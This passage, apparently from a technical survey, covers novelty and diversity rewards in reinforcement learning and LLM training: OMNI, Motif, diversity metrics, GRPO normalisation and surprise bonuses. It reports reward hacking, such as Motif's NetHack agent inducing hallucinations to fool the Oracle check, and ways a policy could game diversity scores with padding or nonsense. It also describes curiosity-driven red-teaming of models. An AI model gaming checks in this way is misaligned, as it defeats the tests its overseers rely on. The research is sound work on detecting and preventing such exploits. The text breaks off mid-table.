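Neither distance nor learnability guarantees that a new behaviour is worth having. Lehman and Stanley pointed out that novelty search could go on forever producing robots that stop at slightly different points in a maze. Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness, because an agent can keep earning the reward by learning old train timetables.

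Both researchers joined a project, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), that used a language model to filter out such tasks. The paper gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement may be learnable, but learning another one adds little.

OMNI first estimates learning progress from recent changes in the agent's success rate on each task. It then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's chance of selection by 0.001.

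The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. They took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added 90 boring ones, mostly repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks that always ended in failure. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

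| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, all tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent learned more tasks overall, even though the program rarely selected the boring repeats. Practising varied skills apparently helped the agent with those too.

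The boring tasks in this experiment were fairly easy to spot because most followed an obvious numerical pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tried pairs such as "collect wood" and "gather wood", which name the same task, and OMNI again did better than learning progress alone. Later researchers trained classifiers to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too difficult. OMNI may have led mostly because GPT-4 could suggest tasks the agent could learn.

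In OMNI, a language model's judgment of which tasks were interesting affected which tasks the agent practiced. The agent could not game that judgment because it earned reward only for completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues expected Goodhart's law to apply if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks the model judged interesting, and they proposed updating the model with human feedback.

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the approach to tasks whose environments a language model writes as code. The model cannot read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, so after each new task the program makes a second check, in which it finds the most similar tasks in the archive and asks the model whether the new one is interestingly different. Novelty search had also compared each new behavior with its nearest neighbors in an archive, but it used a distance formula instead of a model's judgment.

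### Rewarding what a model prefers

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model's judgments to reward an agent playing *NetHack*, a game that describes many events in short messages. They showed the language model Llama 2 the messages from about 500,000 pairs of observations from earlier games and asked which observation in each pair was better. They then trained a smaller network to predict these preferences and used its output as a bonus.

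The highest-rated messages included "The door opens." and "You find a hidden passage." A conventional novelty bonus rewards the agent when it sees what is behind the door, whereas Motif rewards it earlier, for opening the door. Motif therefore rewards steps that usually lead to discoveries, so the agent does not have to work out which earlier action made a discovery possible.

The full bonus is

bonus = preference score / N³

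where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. A message's second appearance earns an eighth as much as its first, and its third earns a twenty-seventh. Scores below the median earn nothing. When the researchers removed the division by N³, the agent fell into endless loops. The language model favored using armor and weapons, but in this version of the game the agent had no action for doing so, and it kept trying.

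The count treats two messages as the same only if their wording matches exactly, which leaves a possible loophole. A message about three gold pieces and one about four count separately, so a slight change in the text earns the full bonus again. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed that the language model tended to choose longer messages.

An agent trained only on Motif's bonus got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. In tasks that required reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents using random network distillation or the task reward alone never succeeded, but Motif's agent made substantial progress. Killing the pet raises the game score, and an agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99% of games, compared with 33% for an agent trained on the bonus alone.

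### Success by hallucination

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. With both the bonus and the task reward, Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues discovered that it hardly ever left the first level.

The agent had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game. The agent approached a monster without attacking and waited. If the agent lived long enough, the monster might appear as the Oracle. The success test checked only how nearby characters appeared, so it marked the task complete.

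The agent gamed the task reward here, not the bonus, but the bonus taught it to survive long enough to find the trick. An agent trained only on the task reward never found it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that each produced acceptable behavior on their own produced a cheat when combined.

Lowering the bonus weight is not an obvious remedy. The bonus already had a weight of only 0.1, compared with 10 for the task reward. Reducing it further might have prevented the trick, but only by leaving the agent too weak to survive until it met the mold. Correcting the checking program was easier. The researchers required the agent to find the Oracle while not hallucinating, and it could still complete the task, though less often.

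Rewording the instructions to Llama 2 also changed the agent's behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues kept nearly the same meaning but asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message more likely to show improvement. The agent trained on the resulting bonus went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle, as intended. The two sets of instructions gave similar results in the ordinary game-score task, so testing only on that task would not have revealed that one of them led to cheating in the Oracle task.

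A better judge would not necessarily have prevented the cheating, even though Llama 2 is far weaker than the language models of 2026. In the original Oracle task, agents trained with the largest version of Llama 2 were recorded as succeeding much more consistently than those trained with the two smaller versions. With the original instructions, most of those successes were probably hallucinations.

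## 2020–2026: which diversity measures ignore meaningless variation

A trainer who wants to reward varied text needs a score for how much a set of answers varies. To calculate it, the trainer must decide what makes two answers the same and how to combine the differences between many answers into a single number. No formula for combining differences can fix a poor test of sameness. If the test counts an answer as new because of random padding, the padding raises the score under almost any formula.

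### What counts as the same answer

The tests that take the least compute compare words. An n-gram is n words in a row, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU is the average n-gram overlap between answers, so a lower value means more variety. Researchers often subtract it from 1 so that higher means more varied. "The answer is twelve" and "It comes to 12" share no words, so their distinct-1 is 1, the maximum, even though they mean the same thing.

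Length distorts these scores. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) points out that longer answers reuse common words, so distinct-n tends to fall as answers grow, even if their content stays varied. Adding a string of rare words at the end would raise the score again.

Other tests compare embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine similarity of two answers is the dot product of their embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

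The diversity score depends on which features of a text the embedding model represents. *emb-diversity* (2026) measures the effective number of different essays in sets written by people and by language models on the same topics. With embeddings trained to represent meaning, the models scored nearly as high as people (83.8 versus 89.0). With embeddings trained to represent style, they scored about half as high (1.57 versus 3.3).

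In a third kind of test, a person, a language model or a trained classifier judges whether two answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, for example, groups answers by meaning and takes the entropy of the group sizes. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports that the correlation between semantic entropy and word-based measures varies between datasets, and treats this as a sign that semantic entropy measures something different. The low correlations are not evidence of quality, because a noisy measure would also correlate poorly with word-based measures.

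Language models can be good judges, but their answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a model's labels for stories matched people's labels 89.9% of the time, while people's labels matched one another's 91.6% of the time. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) showed GPT-4o pairs of sentence sets in random order and asked which set was more diverse. It chose the second set 87% of the time, so they had to ask for a separate score for each set instead.

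The three kinds of test agree only moderately. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compares them on sets of ten responses that a language model had rated from 1 to 5 for diversity. The n-gram scores were close to their maximum for sets rated 2 or 3, whereas embedding distance kept rising up to 5. A bonus for distinct n-grams would therefore reward very varied answers little more than moderately varied ones.

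### Combining the differences

Let K be the table of pairwise similarities between n answers, with 1s on the diagonal. The common ways to turn K into a diversity score are as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Four identical answers | Four unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Mean distance over all pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | Mean distance from each answer to the closest other one | 0 | 1 |
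| Determinant | det K | 0 | 1 |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n | 1 | 4 |
| Number of distinct meanings | Count of groups after sorting by meaning | 1 | 4 |

The determinant is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. If two answers have the same embedding, the full set spans a flat shape with zero volume, however different the other answers are.

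The Vendi score has a forerunner in ecology. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, objected that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. They proposed

diversity = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

Here pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i, and Z holds the similarities between species. The term (Zp)ᵢ is the expected similarity between a member of species i and an individual picked at random, which Leinster and Cobbold call the species' ordinariness. The number q, called the order, sets how much common species count compared with rare ones. (At q = 1 the formula needs a limit.)

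Six equally abundant species with no similarity to one another each have an ordinariness of 1/6, so the diversity is 6. If the six species are all barnacles and every pair has a similarity of 0.9, each species' ordinariness rises to 0.917 and the diversity falls to 1.09. This diversity is an effective number, like the strategy count that Yu and colleagues use to detect collapse, but it also accounts for similarity.

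At q = 2, the formula is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals picked at random, so it ranks sets of the same size in the same order as average distance does.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) keeps the idea of an effective number but calculates it from eigenvalues, which describe how the embeddings spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so the entropy formula works on them as it does on probabilities. With 2, 4 or 8 equally common and unrelated kinds of answer, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the expected distance between two random picks is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875. The expected distance therefore hardly changes once a set is fairly varied.

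### Three sets of four answers

Suppose a user asks each of three models four times for a way to save water at home. The first gives two ideas, each twice in the same words, and the two ideas have orthogonal embeddings. The second gives four different ideas, but because they share a topic, each pair has a similarity of 0.4. The third gives the same idea four times but adds different random text each time, which lowers the similarity of each pair to 0.1.

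| Measure | Two ideas, each given twice | Four ideas | One idea with four random tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Determinant | 0 | 0.475 | 0.948 |
| Leinster and Cobbold | 2.00 | 1.82 | 3.08 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 3.26 | 3.94 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Average distance ranks the set of duplicates above the set of four ideas. Of the six pairs in the first set, two are duplicates at distance 0 and four are unrelated at distance 1, so the average is 4/6. Leinster and Cobbold's measure ranks the sets the same way for any q, because the answers within each set are all equally ordinary.

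The Vendi score ranks the four ideas above the duplicates. The four ideas have eigenvalues of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which give an entropy of 1.18 and a score of 3.26. The duplicates have only two eigenvalues above zero, so their score can't exceed 2. But this ranking depends on the order q, a setting that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds to the score. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the ranking reverses, with 2.00 for the duplicates and 1.82 for the four ideas. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, both alongside a measure of quality.

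All five embedding-based formulas give their highest score to the set with random tails. Only the count of meanings ranks that set last, because it ignores the tails before combining anything.

Real embeddings may separate ideas less well than this example assumes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. At a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score of four different ideas falls from 3.26 to 2.18.

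*Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) gives a way to judge whether such a similarity is sensible. The similarity between two species determines how many species an equal mixture of them counts as. Under the ecological formula this number is 2/(1 + similarity), so an equal mixture of two ideas with a similarity of 0.7 counts as 1.18 ideas. A trainer who thinks it should count as nearly 2 needs embeddings that give the two ideas a lower similarity.

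If a bonus for varied meanings counted every idea in every answer, a model could collect it by answering with lists. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 of the responses listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% compared time to a river.

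### Keeping the wording varied while changing the content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested diversity measures on real text whose diversity they controlled. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content and structure. Each worker then picked one response and rephrased it five times without changing what it said, which produced a second set that varied in wording but not in content.

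They collected 200 sets for each of three tasks and checked how well each measure separated the two kinds, using the best cutoff. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| Average distance between sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Diversity ratings by other people | 95% | 81% | 89% |

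The word-based scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of set, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Embeddings did much better, and people did best, though even people found replies to comments difficult.

Tevet and Berant also had language models write responses at different temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. Distinct-n tracked temperature best, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for people's ratings. They concluded that raising the temperature mostly changes the form of the text. In one story about a fire, the model repeated "It was a fire" at a low temperature and wrote broken sentences at a high one. A trainer who checked measures only against temperature would have picked distinct-n, which did worst on content.

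They then built a larger benchmark of 6,000 sets, half of them selected so that distinct-n did not correlate with the diversity of the content. The embedding measures did substantially worse on this half, so part of their earlier success had probably come from differences in wording that happened to accompany differences in content.

In pilot tests, human raters gave low diversity scores to sets of texts that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters score quality separately and told them to ignore it when judging diversity.

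### Measures on badly written text

A policy in training can produce much worse text than crowd workers. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested this case using a task in which a model writes sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Their good sets each contained four sensible sentences, some paraphrases of one another. Their poor sets contained grammatical nonsense, sentences with the nouns shuffled, or sentences with all the words shuffled.

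GPT-4o rated every set for diversity, with instructions not to count nonsense as variety. On a sample of good sets, its preferences matched those of trained annotators 80.6% of the time. For sets written by GPT-4-turbo, the table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measure gave the higher diversity score to the same set as GPT-4o.

| Measure | Good text | Poor text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU with three-word runs | 73.5 | 27.6 |
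| Vendi score on n-grams (order 0.5) | 73.7 | 28.8 |
| distinct-4 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance between embeddings | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Vendi score on embeddings (order 0.5) | 80.2 | 81.1 |

Self-BLEU's accuracy on poor text was far below chance. Shuffling a sentence breaks up nearly all its three-word runs, so shuffled sets scored as extremely varied. The Vendi score failed in the same way when it used n-gram similarities, but not when the same formula used embedding similarities. Distinct-4, which is also word-based, improved slightly. The embedding measures were less steady on text by Llama 3.1, where the Vendi score's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 69.8%.

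These percentages come only from comparisons between two good sets or two poor ones. But a policy can choose between good and poor text, and the embedding-based measures scored nonsense as more diverse. Average distance, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 26.8 for the ordinary sentences and 42.0 for the nonsensical ones. Nearest-neighbor distance rose from 20.1 to 35.2. A model rewarded for either measure could raise its score by writing nonsense.

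Nearest-neighbor distance also gave very different scores to sets of paraphrases that each contained two ideas. It was 3.1 for sets with two sentences and one paraphrase of each, but 9.5 for sets with one sentence, two paraphrases of it and one unrelated sentence. The unrelated sentence has no paraphrase in the set, so its large distance raises the average.

### Three axioms

Instead of testing measures on text, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, asked what any sensible formula should do with a given set of distances. They proposed three requirements for sets of a fixed size:

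- Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrink, the score rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item that is not in the set raises the score.
- Continuity: a tiny change in the distances never makes the score jump.

None of the existing measures they examined meets all three.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Yes | No | Yes |
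| Nearest-neighbor distance | No | No | Yes |
| Determinant | No | No | Yes |
| Leinster and Cobbold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vendi score | No | No | Yes |
| Share of unique items | No | Yes | No |

The average distance between 16 points in a unit square is highest, at 0.91, when four points are stacked on each corner. Spreading the points evenly gives 0.71. A policy that maximized average distance would therefore learn a few extreme answers and repeat them, which is a form of collapse.

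The determinant can rise when two answers become more alike. Suppose a third answer has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the first two. Raising the similarity between the first two from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. The third answer is close to a blend of the first two, and making those two more alike makes the third harder to reproduce as a blend, which increases the volume the three answers span.

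In the example for the Vendi score, three points lie on a circle, and moving one away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The eigenvalues depend on the line each embedding lies along but not on which way it points along that line, so an embedding adds less to the score as it turns towards the opposite of another one.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova distinguish between using a diversity measure to compare sets and optimizing it. The measure they call energy is the negative average of 1/distance over all pairs. One duplicate makes it minus infinity, so it cannot rank two sets that both contain duplicates. It works better as a training target, because the quickest way to raise it is to push the closest answers apart.

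They also constructed two measures that meet all three requirements. The first finds the largest product of pairwise distances among groups of each possible size, then adds up these products. The second finds, for each possible distance threshold, the largest group of items that are all at least that far apart, adds up the distances within it, and integrates these sums over the thresholds. Both are NP-hard, so no known method computes them quickly for every large set. But a response group is small enough for a program to check every subset, since sixteen answers have only 65,536.

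Even these two measures disagree about the sets of answers on saving water. The one with products scores the duplicates higher than the four ideas (1 and 0.86), while the one with thresholds scores them lower (1 and 2.16). Both give their highest scores to the random tails (2.16 and 4.86). Any measure that satisfies monotonicity must rank the random tails above the four ideas, because the answers with random tails are all 0.9 apart and the four ideas are all 0.6 apart. The axioms can rule out bad formulas, but they can't rule out bad embeddings because they treat the distances as given.

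The axioms also don't cover sets that grow. Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, required the score to rise whenever a new item joins a set and to stay the same when a duplicate joins. Average distance fails this too. Two answers that are 1 apart have an average distance of 1, and adding a third that is 0.5 from both lowers the average to 0.67. If a model could choose how many answers to give, this measure would penalize it for adding the third.

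### Counting the answers a user would want

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) changed the test for whether two answers are the same instead of changing the formula. It counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, called functional equivalence, two stories with the same plot but different character names are the same answer.

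A classifier was trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs of model outputs to judge whether two outputs match, then tested on another 100. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. To sort ten answers, the program takes them one at a time and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, called distinct_k for k answers, is the number of groups.

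Classifier errors can inflate this count. Suppose the classifier wrongly separates two equivalent answers 20% of the time, independently for each comparison. Ten restatements of one idea would then form about two groups on average. Training a policy on the count would reward restatements that cause these errors.

The benchmark's second score also takes quality into account:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × quality of answer i, if it is new

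Zhang, Diddee and colleagues measure the utility of a set of answers, to which a repeated answer adds nothing. They set the patience p, the probability that the user asks for another answer, to 0.8. A separate model rates each answer's quality from 1 to 10. Ten excellent answers with different content have a utility of 10, while ten copies of one excellent answer have a utility of 2.24.

Taking quality into account changed the ranking of models. Among the 20 models tested, all now superseded, Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, with 6.74 out of ten. GPT-4o gave 2.88, but its utility was higher, at 3.27 compared with 2.81 for Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the smaller model's answers were distinct but not very useful.

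### Diversity among answers that work

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, put a quality gate into the measure itself. They call the result effective semantic diversity:

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among valid answers / number of all answers

One study applied such a measure to computer programs, whose meaning can be checked automatically, without a judge. Each of 108 prompts described the input a program would receive but left open what the program should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on all of those inputs, so renaming variables or adding comments does not raise the score. The test inputs may miss a rare case in which two programs differ, but that error makes the score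 too low, so a policy cannot exploit it.

Shypula and colleagues used this to reexamine the claim that preference tuning makes models less diverse. They compared versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on people's choices between answers or on a reward derived from those choices. The table gives the change, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

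| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity without a quality gate (embeddings for programs, a language model's ratings for stories) | −2.29 | −4.58 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +1.29 | +1.53 |

The tuned models' valid programs repeated one another more than those of models trained only on example responses, but the tuned models still scored higher because they produced many more valid programs. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 8 that work, all with different meanings, and the second writes 28 that work, with 14 different meanings. The second repeats itself more but scores 14/32, compared with 8/32 for the first. If a model's answers already pass the test nearly every time, further training can't raise the share of valid answers much, and the loss of variety would outweigh that gain.

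Shypula and colleagues also defined a version that averages over pairs of programs. As printed, its formula counts a working program and a broken one as different, which leaves a loophole. A model that wrote the same working program 32 times would score zero, but if it broke 16 of the copies, 256 of the 496 pairs would count as different and the score would rise to 0.52. Pairs of one working and one broken program may also have contributed to the result for programs. The formula for stories closes the loophole by multiplying by the quality of both answers, and the stories showed the same gain.

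### Testing a measure before training on it

A trainer can look for these faults in advance by changing answers in ways that should not matter and checking whether the diversity score changes. A simple way to start is with several copies of one good answer. The changes must differ between copies, because translating them all into French would leave them identical, while translating one into French and another into Korean creates the kind of difference that a policy could exploit.

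| Change | Score should | Measures most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase each copy differently | Stay the same | distinct-n, Self-BLEU |
| Pad each copy with different irrelevant text | Stay the same | Word-based and embedding measures |
| Reformat the copies as a list, a table or plain prose | Stay the same | Embedding measures |
| Translate the copies into different languages | Stay the same | Word-based measures, embeddings trained on one language |
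| Replace a copy with a new idea of equal quality | Rise | Determinant, if other copies remain |
| Replace a copy with nonsense | Not rise | Any measure without a quality gate |

The last two rows are needed because a score that never changed would pass the first four. They also give the trainer a reference for judging how large the other score changes are. Four copies of one answer have a Vendi score of 1. In the invented example, adding random tails raises the score to 3.94, while four real ideas raise it only to 3.26, so a policy would get a larger bonus for adding random tails than for producing new ideas.

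No list of changes is complete, and training effectively searches for the ones the trainer left out. The trainer therefore has to repeat the tests on the policy's own answers during training, and should never judge a policy only by the measure it was trained on. Any second measure needs a different test of sameness as well as a different formula. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found that average distance, nearest-neighbor distance and the Vendi score agreed almost perfectly on poor text when all three used the same embeddings, so any one of them would have been a weak check on the others.

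*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures diversity more broadly, reporting embedding distance, word overlap and the Vendi score for 15 tasks. For all but the programming tasks, it also tests whether answers logically agree or conflict. If the score used in training rises while other kinds of measures stay flat, the policy has probably found variation that only the training bonus rewards.

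## 2024–2026: language models rewarded for unlikely or unusual wording

Rewarding a language model for unusual wording takes little computation, because a program can count the words an answer shares with other answers or look up the probability a model gave each word. Neither measure distinguishes a new idea from random padding, so the outcome depends on which answers earn the bonus and how the training method turns rewards into updates. In one widely used method, a bonus of almost any size can become the only thing a model learns from.

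### A prompt writer rewarded for novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write prompts that test other models. Its task reward was higher when a prompt drew an unwanted response, since developers want to find such prompts before release. With this reward alone, the small model found a few effective prompts and kept repeating them.

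Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus and two novelty bonuses. The entropy bonus doesn't depend on what the model has written before. The novelty bonuses depend on how similar each prompt is to all the prompts written earlier in training, with one measuring shared n-grams and the other embedding similarity. A model that keeps picking at random from the same ten prompts maintains an entropy of log 10 (2.30) indefinitely, but its novelty bonuses fall as it repeats itself. In the experiments, the entropy bonus alone raised variety slightly by embedding distance and not at all by n-gram overlap. All three bonuses together produced the most varied prompts, which were about as effective as before.

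Random letters would score well on all three bonuses, so Hong and colleagues penalized the model for gibberish and for moving away from the probabilities of the pre-trained model it started from. They had to tune the weight of the novelty bonuses to keep them from dominating the training, and they warn that the right weight may depend on the model and the task.

### How group-based training uses rewards

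Hong and colleagues used a training method in which a second network estimates how much reward to expect. Many trainers have since adopted Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network and compares answers with one another. The policy writes a response group, often of eight answers, and a checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then calculates an advantage for each answer:

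advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. If four of eight answers are right, the mean and standard deviation (the spread) of the rewards are both 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero.

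Suppose a trainer now adds a bonus of λd, where d is an answer's diversity score and λ (lambda) is the weight. In a group where every answer is right, the rewards are 1 + λd. Their mean is 1 + λ × (mean of d), and their standard deviation is λ × (standard deviation of d). The advantage is therefore

λ(d − mean of d) / (λ × standard deviation of d) = (d − mean of d) / standard deviation of d

The weight has canceled. The table shows this for four correct answers.

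| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward if λ = 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Reward if λ = 0.001 | 1.0001 | 1.0002 | 1.0002 | 1.0003 |
| Advantage in both cases | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

This group would not have changed the policy without the bonus, but now it pushes the policy towards diversity as strongly as an ordinary group pushes it towards correctness.

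Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same result for a bonus that prefers some reasoning styles over others. They also include the tiny constant that real programs add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. In their program the constant is one millionth, so the weight in the table would have to fall to around 0.00001 before the advantages shrank noticeably.

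The bonus could add or subtract at most 0.05, while agreeing and disagreeing answers were about 2 points apart. The bonus therefore never changed which of the two scored higher, but this limit did not cap the advantage. The reward also came from agreement with the group's most common answer, so a unanimous group could be rewarded for a wrong answer.

The weight does matter in a mixed group. If four wrong answers with a reward of 0 are added to the four in the table, and λ is 0.1, the right answers have advantages of 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.02, and the wrong ones have −1.00. The same difference in diversity that changed the advantage by 1.41 now changes it by 0.02.

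*CONCUR* (2026), which standardizes each reward separately before adding them, gives an example with eight correct answers, seven of which have the same secondary score. If the eighth scores even slightly lower, its advantage is −2.47. In a group where half the answers are right and earn the full secondary score, the same formula gives a wrong answer −1.87. Training can thus push harder against a correct answer with a slightly lower secondary score than against a wrong answer.

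Groups in which all eight answers are right become more common as a policy improves. A policy that solves a problem half the time gets all eight right in 0.4% of groups, while one that solves it 95% of the time does so in 66%. The bonus therefore becomes the main training signal on problems the policy has already learned to solve.

### Removing the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With λ = 0.1, the advantages in the table would then be −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, so the bonus would stay as small as the trainer intended. DAPO leaves out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This also avoids the problem if the program checks correctness. If it checks whether the combined rewards are equal instead, it will keep nearly every group once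 the rewards include a bonus.

Dividing by a small spread also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the squared random error in a prompt's update has a lower limit inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards, so halving the spread quadruples the limit. Li and colleagues found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward came from a noisy learned scorer, but made little difference when the reward was an exact test of correctness.

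### Bonuses for differing from the rest of the group

Subtracting the mean causes a separate problem if the bonus depends on the other answers. An answer that differs from the rest raises both its own bonus and theirs, because distance is symmetric. A trainer who wants a varied group should credit the answer with both effects. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the increase in the other answers' bonuses counts against it.

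Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, calculate how much of the bonus survives. Suppose each of K answers earns its average distance from the others. An answer's distances then add as much to the others' bonuses in total as to its own, so the full effect has a weight of 2. GRPO counts the answer's own bonus once and subtracts 1/(K − 1) of its effect on the others:

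share that survives = (1 − 1/(K − 1)) / 2 = (K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The share is 3/7 in groups of eight, 1/3 in groups of four and zero in groups of two. With only two answers, both earn the same bonus for the distance between them, so the bonus cancels when GRPO compares them. Two correct answers therefore each get an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a nine-billion-parameter model choosing among four options of unequal quality. With groups of two, GRPO put all the probability on the best option, even with a diversity bonus weight of 5. Multiplying the weight by 7/3 makes up for the loss in groups of eight, but no weight does so in groups of two. Reweighting also doesn't fully repair a bonus that multiplies an answer's diversity by its quality. Their method, Team-GRPO, instead credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's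 mean reward.

When all the answers in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels both the lost share and λ, which restores a plain distance bonus in a group of eight to full strength. GRPO with the usual division therefore gives such a bonus too little weight in mixed groups and far too much in unanimous ones.

### Entropy and surprising text

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting visits, as earlier researchers had done in video games. They converted each answer's embedding into a short code and counted how often each code appeared. Most answers fell into the same or neighboring codes, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

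They then used the policy's own probabilities. Their bonus is the average surprise of an answer's tokens:

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log p(token)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the policy gave each one. Entropy is the average surprise over all the tokens the policy could pick. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever one it picks, but the surprise is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. An entropy bonus is therefore the same for a confident mistake as for a hesitant one, while a surprise bonus is smaller for the confident mistake. Dai and colleagues prove that, under their bonus, the correct answers that gain the most probability are the surprising ones, and the wrong answers that lose the most are the confident ones.

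Random text is also surprising and, like a noisy television, stays surprising however long the policy trains. If a policy picks each word of padding at random from a list of 1,000, the surprise is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, per word, even when surprise is calculated from the policy's own exact probabilities.

To limit this, Dai and colleagues capped the bonus relative to the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

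The weight ω changes during training, κ sets the cap on the bonus, and α scales the surprise. Once the bonus reaches the cap, padding the answer doesn't increase it. If a wrong answer scores −1, ω is 1 and κ is 4, the bonus is at most 0.25, so the wrong answer gets no more than −0.75, however surprising it is. If wrong answers score 0, their cap is also 0, and only correct answers can get a bonus.

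With the bonus, the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6%. Whether the bonus helped depended on how its weight changed during training.

| Bonus weight during training | Average accuracy |
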